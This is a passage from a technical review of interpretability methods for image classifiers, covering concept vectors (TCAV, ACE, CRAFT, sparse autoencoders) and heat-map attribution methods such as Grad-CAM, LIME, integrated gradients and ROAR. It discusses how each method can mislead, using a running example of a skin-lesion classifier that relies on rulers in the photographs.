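Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As expected, red was important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Other results revealed associations in the training data. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", and "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, although the researchers had collected only 30 pictures of each concept. The significance test removed a misleading result in which "dotted" scored high for zebras in one layer.

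One test compared TCAV with a known answer, using four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The share of wrong captions differed between networks. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed roughly how much it relied on the picture itself. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people who judged the networks from heat maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

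One medical test applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the mildest grade of disease, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the score suggested a plausible cause.

### How the choice of images and layer affects the result

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that two runs of TCAV on the same network may give different scores, such as 0.7 and 0.5, because the random images differ. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. However, the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because some class images have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can flip the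 sensitivity's sign.

Averaging over s independent runs divides the variance of the score by s. With 2,000 random images, 20 runs of 100 would therefore usually give a more stable score than one run of 2,000. Averaging does not correct errors shared by all the runs, such as a poor choice of concept images.

*Probing the Probes* shows how serious such an error can be. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe on a ResNet-50 to detect horses, using 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 more images without horses that the probe had mistaken for horse images, and trained a second probe with these replacing the real horse images. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way reached 74 percent accuracy on real examples without ever having seen the concept, compared with 81 percent for normal probes.

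The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical, while the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the similarity between same-concept directions comes from the design, since the first probe was used to select the second one's training images. But the accuracies alone show that a probe can do well by detecting what usually accompanies a concept.

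The concept images should also resemble those the network normally processes. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares learned directions with known ones in an artificial dataset. Directions learned from images very different from the network's usual inputs were accurate on those images but matched the true directions poorly. Pictures of rulers on desks would therefore be a bad choice for testing a skin classifier.

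*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested correlated concepts on Elements, a set of artificial images in which the colour, shape and texture of each object were controlled. When all combinations were equally common, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When triangles were the only red shapes in the training data, "red" also scored high. Yet the network recognized every striped triangle in the test set, so it is unlikely to have needed the colour. "Red" scored high because its concept direction had become similar to that of "triangle".

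The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion. In one Elements network, probes identified shapes from every layer with over 93 percent accuracy, but "cross" had a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative one in the next. Nicolson and colleagues also measured how well layers agreed for combinations of 16 concepts and six classes in a ResNet-50. On a scale from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (all on the same side of the random baseline), the average was 0.87, but 14 percent of the combinations scored 0.5 or less. They recommend testing several layers and comparing the directions of related concepts before interpreting a score.

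A concept vector may also depend on position. If every ruler in the concept images lies along the bottom edge, the vector may stand for "ruler at the bottom". A tester can check this by calculating the size of the vector's weights at each position in the feature map.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which images serve as examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in ISIC 2019 and tested it for concepts that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks. The probes were 50 to 65 percent accurate when the examples without the concept were random skin images, and 60 to 75 percent accurate when they were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. Probes for rulers and other possible confounders reached 80 to 90 percent. A hospital may therefore find it easier to get a reliable direction for rulers than for the medical signs the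 network should be using.

### A good classifier can point the wrong way

Even with well-chosen images, the direction that best separates two groups may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a ruler adds 1 to the first of two units and nothing to the second, so the ruler's signal direction is (1, 0). Hair is equally common with and without rulers, and it adds an amount that varies between images but is the same for both units. The best classifier has direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the hair and leaves only the ruler.

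Now let the melanoma score equal the second unit, so that its gradient is (0, 1). Adding a ruler does not affect the score, and the signal direction correctly gives a sensitivity of 0. The classifier direction gives −1 for every photograph, which would suggest that rulers always lower the melanoma score.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) recommend finding the concept's direction by subtracting the average activations of images without the concept from the average of those with it. In the example, hair contributes equally to both averages, so the difference is (1, 0). This works only if the other features are balanced between the groups. If photographs with rulers also contained more hair, the difference would include part of the hair direction.

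Pahde and colleagues tested their method by inserting timestamps into skin photographs and measuring how each image's activations changed. The difference of averages matched this change better than a classifier's direction did in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, but the classifier was better at telling apart images with and without the timestamp. A classifier is therefore the better choice for detecting a concept, and the difference of averages is better for testing whether the concept affects the output.

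The method used to compute a concept's direction can change a TCAV result. In artificial pictures of ten classes of birds, only one body part identified each class, so an accurate network had to use that part, and the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, another CNN, the difference of averages gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier directions gave scores closer to 0.5. For a ResNet-18, every method gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

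### Finding concepts by grouping image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE that needs no named concept and finds candidates in the images of a class:

1. Divide each image into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size and record its activations in one layer.
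3. Group similar segments with k-means clustering, which minimizes Σ‖aᵢ − μᵢ‖², where aᵢ is a segment's activations and μᵢ is the centre of its group. Remove segments that are far from the centre.
4. Calculate a TCAV score for each group.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3, using 50 images per class. The groups of image segments it found were easy to recognize. Given six segments, people identified the one that did not belong 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for concepts labelled by hand. Removing the five most important concepts from images the network had classified correctly made it misclassify more than 80 percent of those images.

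The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network still recognized more than 80 percent of these collages, so it hardly needed the arrangement of the parts to identify those classes.

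ACE can miss rare cues because it discards segments that appear in too few images to form a group. If only three of 50 melanoma photographs contain a ruler, ACE may discard the ruler segments. It also assigns each segment to just one group, even if the segment shows both hair and a ruler.

### Factorizing activations with CRAFT

CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues presented in *CRAFT* (2022), lets each piece of an image contain several concepts. It starts from all the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because correctly classified images alone could hide a bias. CRAFT takes rectangular crops of these images and averages each filter's feature map into one number. This gives a table A, with a row for each crop and a column for each filter. Non-negative matrix factorization then solves

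minimize ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. For example, let "ruler" be (1, 1, 0) and "mole" be (0, 1, 2) in a layer with three filters. A crop with activations (2, 3, 2) then contains two parts ruler and one part mole. The second filter responds to both concepts, but the factorization still separates them. Because the entries of U and W can't be negative, concepts can only add to each other, which usually makes them easier to recognize.

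If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT selects the 10 percent of crops where the concept is strongest and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer, where its parts may still be separate. CRAFT measures each concept's importance with Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in the class score comes from varying the amount of that concept, including its interactions with others. Unlike TCAV, this doesn't depend on gradients, which Fel and colleagues note become noisier the further a layer is from the output.

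In one case, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which suggests that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow. A heat map could highlight the astronaut's legs but would not show which concept the network had detected there. The concept names are a human interpretation of the crops, and editing the trousers in the photograph would test that interpretation directly. In an experiment on whether explanations help people predict a network's output, CRAFT helped significantly more than heat maps in two of three scenarios.

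### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT summarizes a layer with fewer concepts than it has filters. If superposition is real, a layer may contain many more, although only a few are active at once. Sparse autoencoders suit this situation. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, write one as

h = max(0, W_E(a − b) + c)

â = W_D h + b

Here a is the layer's activations, h is a longer list of hidden units and â is the reconstruction of a. The columns of W_D are the concept directions, and b and c are constants. Training minimizes the average of

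‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second penalizes activity in the hidden units so that only a few are active for each image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained such autoencoders on the first five layers of a CNN whose curve detectors researchers had already studied closely. The known filters covered only some orientations, and the autoencoder found more curve detectors that filled several of the gaps. One known filter responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into a separate feature for each. A third feature still responded to both, but it became weaker and the other two stronger when Gorton increased the penalty, which suggests that it was a flaw of the autoencoder rather than part of the CNN.

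Later layers of InceptionV1 have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton found that many features spread across several branches, after first analysing single branches in the expectation that each feature would stay within one. In a later layer, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found colour features mainly in the branch with the smallest filters, while features for animal parts had roughly 40 to 60 percent of their weight in the branch with 5 by 5 filters. An autoencoder trained on one branch can therefore miss part of what the layer represents.

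Shi and colleagues review several failures, including the splitting of one feature into several. The penalty can encourage this. If "ruler" is (1, 0) and "horizontal" is (0, 1), a horizontal ruler is (1, 1). With one hidden unit for each concept, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single unit for "horizontal ruler", whose direction also has length 1, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 1.41. If the same happens with vertical rulers, no unit represents rulers in general. A tester who switches off the "horizontal ruler" unit may then wrongly conclude that rulers hardly matter.

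An autoencoder can score well without having found the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An autoencoder with random directions is therefore a useful baseline, as an untrained network is for a probe.

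Some hidden units are never or very rarely active. De Santis and colleagues remove the most rarely active units as long as the classifier still works almost as well with the reconstructed activations. They then have a language model name the remaining units, but treat each name only as a hypothesis. Names based on the images that activate a unit most strongly can also be unstable. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* shows mathematically that a fixed activation threshold tends to select images that only just exceed it. Changing the threshold slightly can replace many of these images and make the feature appear to mean something else.

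### Separate directions for reading and writing a concept

An autoencoder learns its concepts by reconstructing activations, including parts that the later layers may not use. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, also use the rest of the network to guide the search for concepts. For each concept, they learn a decoding direction, which measures how much of the concept is present, and an encoding direction, along which the concept changes the activations. In the example with rulers and hair, the decoding direction is (1, −1) and the encoding direction is (1, 0).

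The method needs no concept labels. It groups the activations at individual image positions so that each position belongs to only a few groups, and every group provides a decoding direction w. If x is the activations at a position and z = w · x is the reading, the encoding direction is

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

In the example, z is 1 when a ruler is present and 0 when it is absent, regardless of the amount of hair. If hair and rulers are independent, the formula gives exactly (1, 0).

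Many sets of directions could describe the same activations. To choose among them, Doumanoglou and colleagues add a training term that encourages the concept readings to be uncertain for the same activations as the network's prediction. This favours concepts that influence the output. They also combine each concept's decoding and encoding directions into a map of that concept in a photograph. The decoding direction shows where the concept is, and the encoding direction shows how strongly it affects a class score. A map for "ruler" could therefore be blank either because there is no ruler or because the class score does not depend on it, and the two directions would show which.

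The method recovered the correct pairs in artificial data. In real vision networks, its concepts often matched human labels substantially better than those from matrix factorization or principal component analysis. Both results depend on each concept lying along a straight direction and varying independently of other features. If rulers and melanomas occur together in the analyzed images, the encoding direction for "ruler" may still include part of the melanoma signal.

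## Finding the image regions behind a prediction

A concept direction describes how a network responds to a whole collection of photographs. If a skin classifier labels one harmless mole as melanoma, a doctor may also want to know which part of that photograph led to the mistake. Attribution methods estimate how much each image region contributed to a score and usually display the estimates as a heat map.

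A heat map is a picture, like a visualization, but it counts as diagnosis because a tester can check it against the network's output. If the highlighted region is removed, the score should fall. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, checked this on a photograph of a truck in which an existing method had highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not supporting the prediction.

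### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, where features tend to represent objects and their parts but still have a position in the image. The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the layer's feature maps, A₁ to Aₙ.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in these maps.
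3. Average the gradients within each feature map. This gives one weight per filter, α₁ to αₙ.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and replace negative values with zero:

heat map = max(0, α₁A₁ + … + αₙAₙ)

Suppose that a layer has two filters with feature maps of 2 by 2 positions, and that the average gradients are 0.5 and −0.25:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
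|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 × filter 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.25 × filter 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Heat map | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Filter 2 responds strongly in the right half of the image, but the heat map is blank there because the filter's feature lowers the class score. A blank region can therefore contain evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues show this evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, this would leave values of 1 and 0.5 on the right and zero on the left.

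Averaging the gradients assumes that a filter has the same effect on the score wherever it responds. If a filter for thin dark lines raised the melanoma score in the left half of an image and lowered it equally in the right half, its average gradient would be zero, and it would contribute nothing to the heat map even though the score depends on it everywhere. The map is also coarse. In AlexNet and VGG it has only 14 by 14 positions, too few to separate the marks on a ruler from the skin between them.

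Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues compared its maps with the results of covering patches of the image. Over 2,510 photographs, the two rankings of regions had an average correlation of 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method. A correlation of 0.254 still leaves a lot of disagreement about which regions matter.

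Grad-CAM can still suggest what to investigate. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82 percent accuracy on test images. The Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the researchers checked the training images and found that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses, the retrained network reached 90 percent on a more balanced test set. A person could easily recognize this cue, but it is harder to determine whether heat maps reveal cues that nobody expects.

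A heat map can correctly locate an object even when the network did not predict its class. Selvaraju and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still marked the right animals. The researchers present this as robustness, but it also means a tester has to read each map together with the class score.

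### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the network's outputs:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, grey out a random selection of segments in each, and record the network's score for every copy.
3. Select a small number of segments, such as ten, that best predict the score.
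4. Fit a linear model to the scores, using only these segments and giving more weight to copies that resemble the original image.

If zᵢ is 1 when segment i is visible and 0 when it is grey, the linear model is

g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K

Fitting minimizes Σ π(f − g)², where f is the network's score for a copy and π is the weight of that copy. Each w then estimates how much its segment adds to the score. Take a photograph with just two segments:

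| Ruler | Lesion | Melanoma score |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.9 |
| Grey | Visible | 0.5 |
| Visible | Grey | 0.6 |
| Grey | Grey | 0.2 |

The model 0.2 + 0.4 × ruler + 0.3 × lesion fits all four scores exactly, so LIME would attribute more of the prediction to the ruler than to the lesion.

This works because the two effects add up. If the effects of segments depend strongly on each other, there may be no linear model that describes the network well, even for small changes to the image. A user can detect this by comparing the linear model's predictions with the network's scores.

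The segments also limit what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a network that labels sepia photographs as "retro". No single segment contains the tint, so hiding segments cannot explain the label. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* calls the choice of segments crucial and notes that LIME's default segmentation algorithm is Quick-Shift. If the algorithm puts part of a ruler and part of a mole in the same segment, LIME cannot show which one matters.

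LIME is also slow because it must run the network many times. In 2016, explaining one of the Inception network's predictions took about ten minutes.

### Deleting regions and learning masks

Prediction difference analysis, which Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed from an earlier method, moves a small window across the image. At each position, it replaces the patch inside the window with ten different samples and averages the resulting class probabilities. If p is the original probability and q is this average, the patch's evidence for the class is

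log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(q / (1 − q))

A pixel's value in the heat map is the average over all the windows that contain it. Using odds instead of probabilities makes changes near certainty count for more. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a value of 3.5, which is more than the 3.2 for a fall from 0.90 to 0.50.

Negative values mark evidence against the class. In one photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the correct label, but parts of its body were evidence against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the body supported the network's second choice, "white wolf". The analysis took an average of 20 minutes per image for AlexNet and 70 for VGG.

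Testing one patch at a time can miss regions that duplicate each other. Suppose that a photograph has a ruler along two of its edges and that either ruler is enough for the network to predict melanoma. Covering one of them changes nothing, so neither appears important. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this by learning a mask for the whole image at once. The mask m assigns each pixel a value from 0 (delete) to 1 (keep), and there are two ways to learn it:

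- The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. It minimizes λ × (deleted area) + (class score).
- The preservation game looks for the smallest region that is enough for the prediction. It minimizes λ × (kept area) − (class score).

Here λ sets the penalty for a large region. In the example with the two rulers, the deletion mask has to remove both, while the preservation mask keeps only one. Both masks are correct, so a user needs to know whether a mask came from the deletion game or the preservation game.

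The method adjusts the mask in 300 small steps. It needs access to the network's gradients to decide how to change each value, despite the "black boxes" in the paper's title. For the label "chocolate sauce" in one photograph, it highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Editing the photograph by hand confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. Fong and Vedaldi suspected that the training images for this label contained more spoons than jars, and the images they looked at seemed to confirm it.

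### Why the filler matters

A CNN needs a value for every pixel, so deleting a region means replacing it with something else, and the network responds to the replacement too. For example, black filler would not hide the black marks on a ruler, and a grey square on a mole adds four sharp edges that the network may never have seen in training.

Fong and Vedaldi compared a constant colour, random noise and a strong blur as fillers. They found that a mask can confuse the network with the filler instead of removing the evidence. In one photograph, the mask left the pole in place and created sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. This problem was more common with constant colours and noise than with blur. To prevent it, they shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels during training, penalized abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and learned a small mask that they then enlarged. On 5,000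 ImageNet photographs, simplified versions of masks learned with blur also quickly lowered the scores with the other two fillers, which suggests that the masks covered regions that mattered whatever the filler.

Zintgraf and colleagues looked for a more natural filler. One option is to copy the patch from the same position in other photographs. They preferred to sample pixels that fit the surrounding area, which produced maps that concentrated more on the object.

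However, this second filler gives little weight to anything the surrounding pixels predict. A small patch in the middle of a ruler is easy to predict from the marks on either side, so the samples may restore part of the ruler. The map would then underestimate the ruler's importance. A larger window would reduce this problem but make the map blurrier.

### The smallest region that is enough

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, extend the preservation game. For each image, they train a small network to produce a mask that keeps or deletes every pixel completely. Training rewards a small, connected region that satisfies three conditions:

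- The network predicts the same label for the masked image as for the original.
- The activations in several layers stay close to the original ones.
- The label stays the same when random noise fills the area outside the mask.

The second condition is meant to rule out regions that produce the right label in a different way than the full image does. In one photograph of a dog, about 5 percent of the pixels were enough to preserve a ResNet-18's prediction. In another, the mask kept part of the leash as well as the dog, which suggests that the network had learned to associate the two.

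A sufficient region is not necessarily the one the network relies on in the complete photograph. In the first example, removing the rest of the image raised the probability of the correct breed from 0.26 to 0.53, so the background had also affected the prediction. The size of the region also depends on the penalty on area, which Suhail and colleagues set to values between 5.3 and 80 in five comparisons with Grad-CAM. These comparisons use individual images, so they do not establish which method is more accurate in general.

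### Gradients for individual pixels

Most tests of attribution concern methods that give every pixel its own value. The simplest method uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Guided backpropagation also calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer during the backward pass, which produces sharper pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation result by a Grad-CAM map. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image.

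Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline, usually a black image. It changes the baseline into the image in small steps and averages the gradient along the way. Pixel i, with value xᵢ in the image and bᵢ in the baseline, receives

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i)

This solves the problem with the melanoma score min(1, 2r), whose gradient is zero when the ruler is fully visible (r = 1). The gradient is 2 between r = 0 and r = 0.5, and 0 between r = 0.5 and r = 1. The average is 1, so the ruler gets credit for the whole rise in the score.

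But a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline always receives zero attribution. With a black baseline, the black marks on a ruler would receive none, no matter how much the network relied on them. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) calls this problem baseline blindness.

### Randomizing the network

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the last layer to the first. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95 percent of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

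The maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. In the first test, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained network.

With random weights, integrated gradients still produced maps showing the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the trained network's map. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. For example, on a handwritten digit with a black background and a black baseline, every background pixel gets zero, whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a person cannot judge a map by how sensible it looks.

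Later studies questioned how much the tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods with unmodified gradients respond to random weights, but found that the results depend on how the weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results also depend on the images. If a photograph shows a single object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object because there is nothing else to highlight.

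The second study therefore used images containing both a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the correct region differed between the two. Simple gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. According to the study, these checks give no reason to prefer one method over the other.

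This result supports guided backpropagation only in part. The networks in that study could ignore one of the two objects completely, whereas an ordinary classifier has to recognize many kinds of object. Kavak and Wachinger found that in such classifiers, guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for every class. It may therefore show what a network ignores, but not why the network predicts one label rather than another.

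### Removing pixels and retraining

Passing a sanity check shows only that a map depends on the network. Researchers often test whether the map ranks the right pixels highest by deleting pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the score falls. An insertion test does the reverse and adds pixels to an empty image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the choice of filler for missing pixels strongly affects how methods rank in both tests.

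Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the effect of the filler with a benchmark called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
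4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better heat map.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. The images therefore still held much of the information needed to classify them, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from testing it on images unlike those it was trained on.

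They applied ROAR to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, and trained five networks for each setting. Simple gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy maps, did worse than a single map. Two variants did much better. One squares the values before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

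In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) removed pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, highest-ranked first, and found no effect on accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the study's own method. The researchers suspected its smooth maps were the reason, and the difference disappeared when they smoothed their own.

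In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) examined this effect by erasing half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using a heat map to choose the pixels. A retrained network still reached 71 percent accuracy when the erased pixels were scattered, but only 28 percent when they formed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can make up for scattered gaps but not for a large hole. ROAR therefore gives better scores to heat maps that select compact blocks, whether or not the network relies on those blocks.

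Blurring a finished heat map cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later version of the benchmark. Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better score while losing all its information about the network. Their example has two pixels, and the label always equals the first:

- An informative heat map marks whichever pixel the network relies on. Half of the time this is the second pixel, and removing it leaves the label easy to predict.
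- An uninformative heat map always marks the first pixel. Removing that pixel makes the label impossible to predict, so this map gets the better score.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. If a skin classifier relies on rulers in its images, a heat map that highlights them is correct. But a new network trained without rulers can learn to use the lesion instead and may be just as accurate, in which case the rulers would appear unimportant under ROAR. ROAR is therefore better at finding pixels that contain unique information about the label than pixels that a particular network uses.

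### Tests with a known answer

A more direct approach is to build a classifier whose reasons the tester already knows. Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that used at most ten words from any text, and LIME found over 90 percent of these words on average. For images, they deliberately trained a poor classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever an image had snow or a light area at the bottom.

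"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with a classifier that used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. 27 people saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 people mentioned snow as a possible feature and ten trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three still trusted it. The explanations clearly helped, but this flaw was fairly easy to find because snow fills a large part of a photograph and is easy to recognize.

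*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses questions about computer-generated scenes, so the tester knows which objects a network needs to answer correctly. Many evaluations on ordinary photographs check whether the highest value in the heat map lies on the labelled object. This "pointing game" assumes that the network relies on that object. Because the wolf classifier relies on snow, a correct heat map would fail the test, and a misleading one that highlighted the animal would pass.

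### Different networks with the same heat map

Some limits would remain even if every calculation were exact. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the pixels' credits add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Kavak and Wachinger explain that this guarantees a consistent calculation, but not a good choice of baseline or of the path from the baseline to the image.

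Take three networks that look for a ruler R and a dark patch D. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the baseline contains neither:

| Network's score | Credit for ruler | Credit for dark patch | Score with ruler hidden | Score with only the ruler visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R × D (needs both) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (R + D) / 2 (adds them up) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R + D − R × D (needs either) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

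Integrated gradients gives the ruler half of the credit in all three networks, and so does LIME if it weights all four combinations equally. A heat map that only divides up credit would therefore look the same for all three, even though hiding the ruler would remove the first network's whole score, halve the second's and leave the third's unchanged.

How the credit is divided can also depend on the method. Integrated gradients introduces the ruler and the dark patch at the same rate. A method that introduced the ruler completely before starting on the dark patch would give all the credit in the first network to the dark patch and none to the ruler, though the total would still be 1. The order makes no difference only in networks like the second, where the two effects add together.

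The table also shows why *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the common measures of faithfulness as not equivalent. One measure removes the most important features, and another keeps only those features. In the first network, the ruler seems decisive by the first measure and useless by the second, while in the third network the reverse is true.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 methods on nine measures, using a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and three image collections. The best was a simple variant of integrated gradients that replaces the black baseline with random noise and averages the results over 16 noise baselines. Because the noise differs each time, no pixel colour automatically gets zero credit. The variant came first on seven measures and second on the other two.

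The table shows four of the measures. "Deletion" is the average probability of the correct class as the highest-ranked pixels disappear, so lower is better. "Agreement" is the correlation between the total credit assigned to random groups of pixels and the drop in the score when those groups disappear. "Pointing" is the share of maps whose highest value lies on the object. "Similarity" compares the maps for two classes on the same image, and a value near 1 means the map hardly depends on the class.

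| Method | Deletion | Agreement | Pointing | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation (ResNet-50 only) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Guided Grad-CAM (ResNet-50 only) | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Simple gradients, absolute values | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

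Guided Grad-CAM had the highest pointing score, but its values were unrelated to how the network's score changed when pixels were removed. It locates objects well without explaining the prediction. Even the method whose values best matched these changes reached an agreement of only 0.21, so its maps are more reliable for ranking regions than for predicting how far the network's score will fall.

Several recent methods use generative models to choose the baseline and a curved path from it to the image. Kavak and Wachinger found this extra work unnecessary. A single noise baseline with a straight path did significantly better than one of these methods in 23 of 48 tests and worse in five.

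The results have limits for diagnosis. Kavak and Wachinger explained only correct predictions, whereas a tester often wants to understand a mistake. They filled deleted areas with the average colour and did not retrain the networks, so another filler might change the ranking. They also left out ordinary Grad-CAM, LIME and learned masks.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested whether one can guarantee that a pixel's importance stays the same under small changes to the image. On a ResNet-18, two methods, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), combined this robustness with good localization and a steep drop in the deletion test. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting scores. LRP divides the score among the activations of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Some maps of the final layer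 also did well in the deletion test despite poor localization.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows that a method can also reach a leading insertion score by optimizing for it directly. The network then labels the partly filled images correctly, but through internal computations that the original photograph does not trigger. Suhail and colleagues try to prevent this by matching activations.

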